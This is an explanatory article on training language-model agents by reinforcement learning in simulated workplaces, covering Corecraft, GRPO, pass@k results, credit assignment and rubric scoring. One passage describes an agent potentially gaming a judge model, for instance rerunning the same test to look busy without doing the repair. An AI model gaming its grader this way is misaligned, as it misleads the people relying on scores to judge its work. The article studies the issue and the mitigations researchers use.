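# Reinforcement learning in scored environments as a route to general workplace competence

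## What is a scored environment, and what is it supposed to produce?

Reinforcement learning in scored environments is a method of training artificial intelligence (AI) systems to carry out tasks. Developers place a language model in a simulated setting, such as a copy of a company's files and software, give it a piece of work, score the result, and adjust the model to make behaviour that earns high scores more likely. They repeat this many thousands of times. AI companies first applied the method on a large scale to mathematics and programming, and have since extended it to office work such as customer support, spreadsheets and expense claims. Researchers and companies disagree about whether it produces a model with general competence at professional work or one that does well only on work resembling what it practised.

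### One task, from instruction to weight update

Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments to AI developers, built a simulation of a fictional online PC parts retailer called Corecraft Computers. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained a model inside it. The model works as a customer support agent and has 23 tools for searching and changing over 2,500 records (customers, orders, products, warranty terms, support tickets).

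In one of its tasks, the agent has to check whether the parts for a PC build fit together, identify any problem, recommend a fix and work out the new price. It calls one tool to retrieve the order and others to look up the parts in the catalogue, and finds that the motherboard and the case are incompatible. It recommends a different case and recalculates the total. The attempt ends when the agent gives its final response, and the simulated records stay as its tool calls left them. A second language model then compares the response with criteria that an expert wrote for the task. A typical Corecraft criterion is that the response should point out a power supply too weak for the graphics card. The score is the share of criteria met, so an agent that finds the right case but gets the total wrong still earns partial credit.

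In training, the model attempts each task 16 times, using a separate copy of the company for each attempt. A language model's output involves chance, so the attempts differ, and usually their scores do too. The training program compares the scores and adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, to make the choices in the better attempts more probable. The updated model then attempts more tasks. No expert demonstrates the solution at any point.

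Corecraft as a whole is a *scored environment*, a simulated setting with tools, files and starting conditions in which an agent attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The industry term is "RL environment". A *task* is one instruction inside it, together with the *grader* that judges the result. An *attempt* is one complete run from instruction to final result, called a "rollout" or "trajectory" in papers. The *reward* is a number, computed from the grader's score, that training is designed to increase. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI, and found that the boundary between "environment" and "task" is somewhat fuzzy in practice.

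Graders come in several kinds. In Corecraft, a model grades the agent's final response against a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria that a good result must meet. Other graders check what the agent produced rather than what it reports. *ClawGym II* (2026), for example, describes rule-based grading, in which a program runs tests on the final files or looks for an exact match. The agent normally cannot see the grader. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, describes environments in which the agent receives the files and the instruction but cannot see the solution plan or the checks.

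An *agent*, in this setting, is a language model plus a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. According to Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a harness needs at least standing instructions, a set of tools, and some way of managing how much of a long record the model still has in view. A model can adapt to one particular harness, so Xiaomi varied the harness as well as the tasks during training.

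A benchmark has all of these parts but no weight update, so its score measures the agent without changing it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), for example, includes an expense claim in which the agent collects documents from an inbox, checks the charges against a bank account and fills in a reimbursement form according to the company's guideline. Developers can use the same kind of simulation for training or benchmarking, though an employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

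Scored environments can also supply examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples, such as successful attempts by a stronger model, instead of reinforcing its own scored attempts. Many developers use both methods. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had their model imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, before starting reinforcement learning, because their own model rarely got far enough through a long office task to earn a pass. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) follows the same order for office documents, with 3,000 examples for imitation and 1,000 separate tasks for reinforcement. The Tencent and Fudan team used only imitation. They built about 16,700 environments, let an agent attempt the tasks, and fine-tuned models on the resulting records. Their models improved on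 all five benchmarks they tried, which is evidence that scored environments are a good source of examples to copy, but not evidence about reinforcement learning. Reports of gains from "training on environments" often need checking to see which method was used.

### From text prediction to office work

Training in scored environments comes late in a language model's development. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across huge collections of web pages, books and code, and acquires most of its knowledge. Nothing in that stage depends on whether an action worked. Training on human preferences, which OpenAI's InstructGPT made prominent in 2022, adds a judgement of quality. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Scored environments also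 use reinforcement learning, but the score now reflects whether the agent accomplished something, often after many actions with tools. This distinction is less clear when a judging model applies a rubric, since the score then depends again on a model's reading of a text.

Barber and Denain trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. DeepSeek-R1 followed in 2025 and, according to Mehta and colleagues, demonstrated that reasoning abilities can emerge from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards alone. Mathematics and code were the obvious places to begin because answers are easy to check: a grader can compare a number with the correct answer or run a program against tests. Most mathematics problems hardly need an environment, since the model can solve them without tools.

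Office work needs more preparation, because someone has to simulate the software and decide what counts as a good memo. Developers are building environments for it anyway. Barber and Denain's interviewees named enterprise workflows, such as updating customer records or building a pivot table, as a major area of growth. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI, another supplier of training data, said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That is one vendor's account of its own business, but the simulations have clearly become elaborate. The radio station WOWO, relaying a report in *The Atlantic*, describes simulated workplaces with financial records, performance reviews and office gossip, including Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer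 created by the company Turing. By October 2026 Xiaomi was mixing professional workflows with coding, visual design and cybersecurity in a single training run, and reported thousands of environments for the workflows.

### Two forms of the claim

AI developers train models in environments like Corecraft, where the model acts as a support agent at a fictional shop, because they expect the trained model to be useful elsewhere. That expectation takes two forms, which need different evidence.

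The *transfer form* holds that practice on some work builds skill for other work. Mehta and colleagues argue that their model learned to break tasks into steps, respect constraints and structure its responses, and that none of these skills is specific to PC parts. Jeong and Yoon (2026) make a broader claim in *AgentMercury*. They generated 4,783 simulated business environments across 14 industries and trained a small model in them. Its score rose from 12.3 to 15.7 on a benchmark of enterprise tasks, and from 45.9 to 56.0 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Business simulations are unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so if the gain is robust, the training must have changed something more general than the model's knowledge of business, though the scores alone cannot identify what.

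The *coverage form* is the claim that enough environments will include most work directly, so that little has to carry over from one kind to another. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) does not need to assume this, but the claim depends on what its index rates, which is how easy it would be, for each task in an occupation, to define an environment with a reward signal, a setting that software can simulate and an outcome that someone can verify. The index treats even subjective tasks as feasible if they break down into verifiable criteria. A high rating means that a developer could build the environment. It does not show whether anyone will, or whether an agent trained there would do the task well in a real office.

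Chetan Rane, who heads Scale AI's product work on agents and environments, gave Kantrowitz a view closer to coverage. He said there is proof of some generalisation but that "there are fundamental limitations", and he sees AI companies diverging as they concentrate on different kinds of work. A company that sells environments benefits commercially if each one teaches widely useful skills, but also if customers need a separate environment for every kind of work.

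The two forms can fail separately. If skills carry over poorly, the transfer form is wrong, but coverage only becomes more expensive to achieve. If a large part of professional work resists simulation or scoring, the coverage form is doubtful, and the transfer form holds only if skill gained on scorable work extends to the rest. Even the coverage form needs some generalisation, because no simulated order will be identical to a real customer's.

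### Four distances of generalisation

The further new work is from the work an agent practised, the more the agent has to generalise. The support agent at Corecraft can illustrate four such distances, which are worth distinguishing because success at one does not establish that an agent can manage the next.

The shortest is *a new task in the same environment*, such as an unfamiliar order at the same shop, with the same tools and policies. Mehta and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 tasks and kept 150 others out of training as *held-out tasks*. The *pass rate*, here the share of held-out tasks on which the response met every criterion, rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. They divided the tasks at random, so the held-out tasks came from the same simulated company as the training tasks. The model therefore did more than memorise individual answers, but it may have improved only by learning how this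 one shop works.

*A new environment for similar work* removes that help. The support agent now serves a different retailer, with other records, tools and rules. Corecraft's search tool shows why this is harder. It returns at most ten results per call and gives no explicit warning when there are more, and even strong models have reported the first ten as the complete list. With practice, an agent might learn to always run this particular search again, or it might learn that a list which stops exactly at the limit is probably incomplete. Either lesson would raise its score on held-out Corecraft tasks, but only the broader one is sure to help at a shop whose tool stops at fifty. On τ²-Bench Retail, a customer service benchmark from outside Surge, the Corecraft-trained model improved from 68.7% to 76.1%, so at least some of what it learned was usable in another shop.

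Even a change of harness between training and testing can affect a model's score. In *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents*, the Tencent and Fudan team fine-tuned one model on attempts made in the Claude Code harness and another on attempts made in the OpenClaw harness. On one benchmark, run in Claude Code, the first model scored 24.2 and the second 16.1. On a different benchmark, run in OpenClaw, the second model scored higher. Both models learned by imitation, so the effect might be weaker or stronger with reinforcement learning.

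*Near transfer* is improvement on new tasks or in new environments that resemble the training work. *Far transfer* is improvement on a kind of work absent from training, as when the support agent has to repair a program. Mehta and colleagues' model improved from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks include managing server software and grading coursework. But Toolathlon also contains online-shop tasks, and they report scores by category only for the trained model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from work unlike customer support.

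Ritchie and colleagues separate the training tasks from the test more cleanly, though they start from general office work, not customer support. They trained a model on 363 office tasks, none involving software engineering, and its pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of problems in real code repositories, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. This was one model and one training run. They compared only the starting model with the finished one, so part of the gain could have come from the imitation stage rather than from reinforcement learning. Work absent from the scored tasks is also seldom absent from pretraining, which complicates any test of far transfer in language models. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that practice on office tasks may have made the model more reliable at using knowledge it already had. That would still be valuable to an employer, but it would give less reason to expect gains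 in an occupation the model knew little about to begin with.

*The whole job* is the longest distance. *Whole-job competence* is the ability to carry continuing responsibilities, including deciding what needs doing. For example, the same unsuitable case may keep turning up in customers' orders at a shop. Without being told to do each step, the shop's support agent has to notice the problem, decide whether to raise it with the people who run the catalogue, and check a week later that they fixed it. *WorkWorlds* (2026) contrasts a job interview, where the candidate receives proxy work designed to reflect real work, with employment, where work usually arises from the workplace itself. An agent could pass every assigned task in a support environment without ever having to choose what to work on.

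In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software company with 175 tasks and simulated colleagues whom the agent could message for information. They cautioned against using its scores to judge whether any particular job faced full automation, because they had not covered the full range of tasks in any occupation. They had also focused on tasks with well-defined goals and success criteria, which are the easiest parts of a job to put into an environment.

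## How do scored attempts change a model, and can they teach it anything new?

Whether practice at Corecraft prepares an agent for another shop or another occupation depends partly on what the weight update changes in the model. Many of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an update method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and here it is the language model itself.

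### From scores to weight changes

GRPO treats all the attempts at one task as a group and converts the reward of each into an *advantage*:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the agent tries eight times to repair an incompatible PC build, and a pass/fail grader gives two attempts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If six of the eight had succeeded, each success would have received only +0.58 and each failure −1.73, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

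The program then works through each attempt token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). It adjusts the weights to make the tokens the model wrote more probable in that context where the advantage is positive, and less probable where it is negative. Larger advantages produce stronger adjustments, but once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, the method stops rewarding further change in the same direction.

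Other algorithms compute the advantage differently. An older one, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt should go, whereas GRPO uses the group mean. The choice of algorithm seems to matter little. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with six algorithms, and its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, depending on the algorithm. All six learn from attempts that the model itself produces, so none of them can reward an approach that the model never tries.

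### Tasks that teach nothing

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the attempts, although the developer has paid to run them.

The chance that a group of attempts is mixed, with some passing and some failing, depends on the model's chance of passing the task, p, and the number of attempts in the group, G. If the attempts are independent, they all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1−p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G.

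| Chance of passing one attempt | Mixed group with 8 attempts | Mixed group with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

These figures help explain which tasks developers ask for. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested also including some tasks at 0%, because they may become learnable once the model has improved on easier ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training a software engineering agent with 64 attempts at each task, 16 tasks at a time, and up to 200 turns of interaction per attempt.

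Partial scores make uninformative groups less common. If one Corecraft attempt meets 40% of the criteria and another meets 60%, their advantages differ even though both would fail a strict test. However, the model may improve on the easy criteria without ever completing the task.

Another remedy is to begin with supervised fine-tuning as a warm-up, as Ritchie and colleagues did with their office tasks. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests this on an artificial task that requires applying four text transformations in sequence. The warm-up brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Without the warm-up, accuracy under reinforcement learning stayed below 3%, even with twice as much training.

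### One score for hundreds of actions

A mixed group shows which attempts went well but not which actions made them go well, which researchers call the *credit assignment* problem. Standard GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, as Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lean4AgenticRL*. If a support agent opens the wrong customer's record, notices, and then solves the problem, training makes the mistaken lookup more likely, along with every other step. If another attempt finds the right replacement part but gets the total wrong, training discourages the good search too.

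Over many attempts these errors partly cancel, because useful actions appear more often in successes than in failures. Longer tasks need more attempts, since each action has less influence on the result.

Wang and colleagues tried to provide more detailed feedback. Their system divides an attempt at a programming task into stages and checks whether each stage achieved its goal. In a successful attempt, the basic reward of +1 becomes 1.5 for steps in a stage that achieved its goal and 0.5 for steps in one that did not. In a failed attempt, the corresponding values are −0.8 and −1.2. The system then compares steps with those from the same stage in other attempts, so a group in which every attempt failed still contains differences to learn from.

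These extra rewards had to be limited because a language model judges some of the stages, and an agent might learn to satisfy the judge without doing the work. For example, it could keep rerunning the same test to look as though it were trying different repairs. The system therefore penalizes such empty actions and uses stage rewards only when none of a group's attempts pass or at least 75% do. The two models trained this way beat their starting models by an average of 9.89% across three benchmarks, but that gain comes from the whole training recipe, not the stage rewards alone.

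How much step rewards help depends on how accurately each step is judged. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested step rewards on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which a program can calculate the exact value of every move. Accurate step rewards helped there, especially when the agent had few turns. On BFCL, a tool-use benchmark without such exact values, two methods designed to give denser feedback did about as well as plain GRPO. Office work is closer to BFCL, because nobody can calculate the exact value of a single step, such as opening a particular email during an expense claim.

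### How much can a score teach?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that scarce feedback limits what this kind of training can achieve. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), he compares how much information a model receives in each stage of training. In pretraining, the model predicts every token, and for most of the process each token provides about 3 bits of new information. A pass/fail grader provides at most one bit for a whole attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token attempt, and at most a millionth of a bit per token for a million-token attempt.

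A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit of information per attempt, and only when the pass rate is 50%. At a pass rate of 2%, the average is about 0.14 bits, because most results are predictable failures.

Ord's best guess is that the drawback of reinforcement learning is a loss of breadth. Pretraining covers fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics as well as the subjects developers had in mind, so a model that improves on one subject tends to improve on others. Reinforcement learning has historically produced specialists. DeepMind hoped its Atari-playing agent could use what it learned in one game to help with others, but found that training on one game usually impeded learning another. Ord expects unplanned abilities to appear less often as reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's training. If he is right, it is harder to claim that training on scored tasks will make a model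 better at other workplace tasks.

There are several replies to Ord's argument, some of them his own. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and are little guide to how much it does learn. Partial scores can raise those limits. Some bits are also more valuable than others. Whether an agent completed its task is nearly always worth knowing, whereas much of the information in web text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment.

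The argument also does not show by itself that returns will diminish. Even if reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining for the same gain, each further doubling of computation could still help as much as the last. Returns diminish only if the information per unit of computation keeps falling, which could happen if attempts keep getting longer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* provides separate evidence on this point. It estimates from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that matching the gain from 100 times more computation when a model is answering typically takes 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning.

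One bit of information is enough to choose between two approaches that a model already uses equally often, but far too little to teach it an unfamiliar accounting standard. Ord's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that training creates new abilities than to the idea that it makes existing ones more reliable.

### More reliable, or more capable?

Yue and colleagues tried to determine whether training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They used a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds on a problem in 1% of attempts will usually fail it on a single try, but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the trained model should lead when k is small, and the untrained *base model* should catch up when k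 is large. If training adds abilities, the trained model should still lead when k is large.

They compared base and trained versions of several open models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Both versions received the same prompts, and up to 1,024 attempts on some benchmarks. The trained models led at first and the base models caught up, usually overtaking them. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on unseen problems from the Omni-MATH collection as training went on:

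| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (pass@1) | Solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, a model was nearly three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the range of problems it could solve at all was slightly smaller. With repeated attempts at the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

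Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's figures, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers and found that most of the problems had at least one correct answer reached by valid reasoning. The pattern also held for programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely. They attribute the pattern to the number of possible outputs, which is far too large for a language model to explore at random. The model instead produces outputs that pretraining has made plausible, and reinforcement learning selects among them. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one raised performance at every number of attempts in their experiments.

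This finding matters less to an employer than it might seem, because a company cannot let an agent file an expense claim 256 times and keep the correct version unless it can reliably identify that version. Getting 28 out of 100 tasks right at the first attempt instead of 10 is a large practical improvement, even if the model has learned nothing new. The finding matters for predicting how far training can go, since an agent that only becomes more reliable will eventually reach the limits of its base model.

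Later work has supported Yue and colleagues in some conditions and contradicted them in others. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) researchers, however, argued in 2025 that much longer training on more varied tasks takes a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and colleagues had left open whether greater scale would change their result, though more training lowered pass@256 in their own runs.

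*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. It followed mathematics problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and a fair number became solvable during training. Other problems stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Some of the gains may be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% probability of failing 256 times in a row. A fresh set of attempts would therefore produce some new solutions even without training.

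The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that when a model had already been trained to imitate solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Imitation training can therefore make reinforcement learning possible while reducing how much new ability it adds.

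### Combining skills

If training teaches a model to combine two skills it already had but never used together, the model has gained a new ability. Researchers usually test this with artificial tasks, because the pretraining data of ordinary language models is too large and too poorly documented for them to tell which combinations a model has already seen.

Results conflict on when reinforcement learning can teach a model something new. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that a model which starts with the component skills stays ahead after reinforcement learning even at 512 attempts, which points to a new ability. A model that had instead memorised the combined task beforehand lost its advantage by 32 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model had every component skill it needed, but reinforcement learning produced no improvement unless the model had first imitated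 some two-part examples. With those examples, it learned to solve problems with three to five parts. The paper notes that this is in tension with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

Practising skills separately seems to be a poor substitute for practising them together. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a model trained on single skills did little better than its base model on problems that required switching between skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on isolated mathematical skills, limited gains on combinations, and accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. But models trained on two-part problems get much better at three-part ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems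 for a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way, compared with 40.3% for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning.

If this holds for office work, an environment where the agent reads a contract, corrects an invoice and then explains the correction to the client may teach something that three separate tasks would not. But mathematics problems and text puzzles are weak evidence for that, and they leave out what most distinguishes an agent, its ability to act, see what happens and change course.

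### Agents with tools

Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that this kind of interaction might let training go beyond the base model. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested the idea with a 7-billion-parameter model and a search tool. The hardest questions required two searches, with the second depending on the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The researchers trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning on 200 problems and another by imitating expert solutions to the same problems.

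With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77, the reinforcement-trained model 81 and the imitation-trained model 73. Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of what the agent can do, but with only six changes, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if gains and losses were equally likely. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the same model gained three and lost three. The comparison with imitation is firmer, since the reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model did not and missed only one that it did. On a single attempt, however, the reinforcement-trained model was slightly worse than the base model, at 33.5% against 36.3%.

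*KARL* (2026), which describes agents trained to search for and use information, reports a larger effect. On average, the trained model's best result in two attempts was better than the base model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts is a small number for this test, since the base model needed tens or hundreds to catch up in some of Yue and colleagues' comparisons.

Across four interactive benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues' trained agents beat the base models at every number of attempts tested. Comparing the next actions of a trained agent and its base model in identical situations showed that the trained agent had become better at recovering from errors, but not at avoiding them. It chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake,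 the trained agent completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the base model.

In long tasks, it is hard to distinguish greater reliability from new ability. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and at each step an agent has a 10% chance of making a mistake that it never repairs. Its chance of finishing is less than one in a billion. If it learns to recover from nine out of ten of those mistakes, its chance of finishing rises to about 13%. The base model may have been able to produce every action the agent takes, but it would not have finished the task in any realistic number of attempts. Zhai and colleagues describe their own result similarly, as a "reweighting" of strategies that the base model already had.

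Error recovery has limits as a workplace skill. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained agents' advantage shrank when they had few turns, and on some tasks reversed. Some errors also can't be undone. An agent that notices it has opened the wrong invoice can open the right one, but it can't take back a payment to the wrong supplier.

### Professions that appear rarely in pretraining text

Software engineering is among the best documented occupations, and most models have seen enormous amounts of code before reinforcement learning begins. Marine cargo surveying leaves far less public text. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning can teach new abilities matters more for surveying than for programming, because there is less existing ability to draw out.

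Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran the most direct test in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. The problems had the same structure but appeared in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting was common in pretraining, while the other was rare and appeared only in its simplest form. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations.

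Reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skill over to the rare setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. When the setting made up 1%, the transfer succeeded even on the hardest problems.

Difficulty mattered in a similar way. A model pretrained on problems of 2 to 10 operations became more reliable on problems in that range but gained no new ability there. Practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve occasionally, increased the number of harder problems it could solve within 128 attempts. Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two camps, because studies that found no new ability had mostly tested mathematics and code that pretraining already covered well.

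The 1% figure is not a reliable guide to real professions. These models had 100 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, and changing the setting from a zoo to a school is much simpler than changing the occupation. It is also unclear what would count as exposure to a profession. Text about cargo surveying may be scarce, but a surveyor also reads contracts, compares measurements and writes reports, all of which pretraining covers heavily.

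If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, an agent could improve at the parts of surveying that the base model sometimes gets right, but not at the rest, however many environments a developer built. If it can also combine skills, agents are more likely to learn professions that mostly use familiar skills in unfamiliar ways, but still unlikely to learn those that depend on knowledge practitioners have never written down. Either way, a developer has to get the pass rate above zero before scored practice can do anything, and the less text there is about a profession, the less likely pretraining is to have done this already.

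An environment can supply what is missing by including the manuals and past reports that a new employee would consult, though the agent then has to use them well. Zhang and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, called *mid-training*, in which the model kept learning from text that focused on problems at the edge of its ability. With the same total computation, this beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. For a profession with little documentation, someone would first have to write that text or record those demonstrations, and the people able to do so are mostly its practitioners.

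## How is professional work turned into tasks a machine can score?

Practitioners often help build scored environments, but how much they contribute varies. Some companies hire experts to write every task and its rubric by hand. Others ask experts only to describe how they work, and have language models build the rest.

### From a workflow to a workspace

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents*, by a team from Tencent and Fudan, presents WorkForge, a system in which experts only have to describe a workflow. Their description, called a "scene blueprint", has four parts: the steps and their context, the expected final product, the source documents required, and the decisions that require knowledge of the field. A teacher's blueprint, for example, might cover testing a class on a unit, checking the answers, grouping the errors and writing explanations for the students.

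The blueprint contains no actual students or answers, so it can be reused for many workspaces. An agent searches the web for suitable files, previews them and downloads a set, keeping their original folder structure. The average WorkForge workspace contains 42 files. One of the larger ones, a public library of stock market return data, has 297 files in 16 folders. Some of these files contain monthly and annual figures one after the other, and some use −99.99 to mark a missing value, though nobody made them difficult on purpose.

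Other developers create the contents themselves. At Xiaomi, according to *MiMo-V2.6*, a planning agent decides which files, databases and programs a scenario needs, several agents produce them, and a reviewing agent checks that names, totals and dates agree across the files. Xiaomi also builds local imitations of business software that reproduce its operations and error messages, so thousands of attempts can run from the same starting state without touching a live service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have built replicas of popular web platforms to train agents, according to TechRepublic's *Tech Giants Build Fake Amazon and Gmail to Train AI Agents* (2025). Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, describes start-ups that hire experts in medicine, law and software engineering and build copies of products such as Salesforce, which manages customer records.

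Developers who invent a company, such as Cirrus Sleep, can also invent the kinds of records that a real firm would rarely release. But some real records are for sale. When the transcription company cielo24 closed, its chief executive sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and work tickets through SimpleClosure, a firm that winds down start-ups, according to a *Forbes* report quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. According to index.vn, SimpleClosure says it handled nearly 100 such deals in a year and that each start-up received between $10,000 and $100,000. TechSpot reports that the firm removes personally identifiable information before licensing the data. An archive like this shows how colleagues worked together, but it comes without graders, so someone still has to turn it into tasks.

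### From a workspace to a task

WorkForge writes the task only after it has the files. A model goes through the workspace and records facts that a grader can later rely on. In the stock market library it recorded 12 facts, one of which corrected the assumption that all the international data began in July 1990, because the main emerging markets file begins a year earlier. A model then uses the blueprint and these facts to write an instruction and a hidden solution plan. The system checks the plan's factual claims against the files before writing the criteria.

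In the resulting task, the agent plays a strategist at an investment firm. It must work out which characteristics of shares, such as company size, still predict higher returns, and in which regions. It must deliver a slide presentation, a spreadsheet and a cleaned dataset. The instruction does not mention the missing-value codes or the mixed monthly and annual tables, so the agent has to find such problems itself.

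The grader has 23 criteria. A program checks eight of them, including whether the spreadsheet opens and contains data. A judging model scores the other 15, including whether the agent compared the regions over the same period and treated −99.99 as missing data instead of a near-total loss. Programs apply criteria consistently, but the criteria can still be poor. One of the program's checks looks for the July 1989 start date of the emerging-market file, which a good presentation could leave out because some of the emerging-market data begin only in July 1992 and a fair comparison of all the factors has to start then.

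### How a rubric becomes a score

An invented task shows how the choice of scoring rule affects training. An agent at a firm of architects has to compare three quotes for leasing a printer, from suppliers called Alder, Birch and Cedar, and recommend one in a memo. Birch is the cheapest but requires a 60-month lease, and the firm's finance policy allows no more than 36 months. Alder is the cheaper of the other two. The rubric has five items:

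1. The spreadsheet lists all three quotes.
2. The spreadsheet gives the correct monthly cost of each, including tax.
3. The memo rules out Birch because of the length of its lease.
4. The memo recommends Alder.
5. The memo explains its recommendation clearly to someone who has not seen the quotes.

A program can check the spreadsheet, and a judging model can assess the memo. Suppose the agent makes four attempts. The table shows each attempt's score under partial scoring, which is the share of the five items met, and under all-or-nothing scoring, which requires all five. It also shows the advantage GRPO would calculate from each score.

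| Attempt | Partial score | Advantage | All-or-nothing score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every item | 1.0 | +1.18 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Recommends Alder correctly in a muddled memo | 0.8 | +0.51 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Recommends Birch in a clear memo, with correct costs | 0.6 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Lists the quotes with wrong costs and writes no memo | 0.2 | −1.52 | 0 | −0.58 |

The attempt with the muddled memo got nearly everything right, so training encourages it under partial scoring. All-or-nothing scoring gives it the same score as the attempt with no memo, so training discourages both equally.

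Partial scoring has a different weakness, because it can reward a memo that reaches the wrong conclusion. The attempt that recommends Birch earns 60% of the credit, although the firm's policy forbids the lease. If the other attempts had been worse, its advantage would have been positive, and training would have made that recommendation more likely. An employer might well prefer no memo to a persuasive one that recommends the wrong contract.

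Developers can combine the two rules. For some programming tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* multiplies the test result, which is 0 or 1, by one score for the quality of the solution and another for how the agent worked. Code that fails the tests therefore gets zero, and the result for code that passes depends on the other two scores. A similar rule for the printer task would give no credit to a memo that breaks the lease policy and partial credit to the rest.

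### Testing the grader

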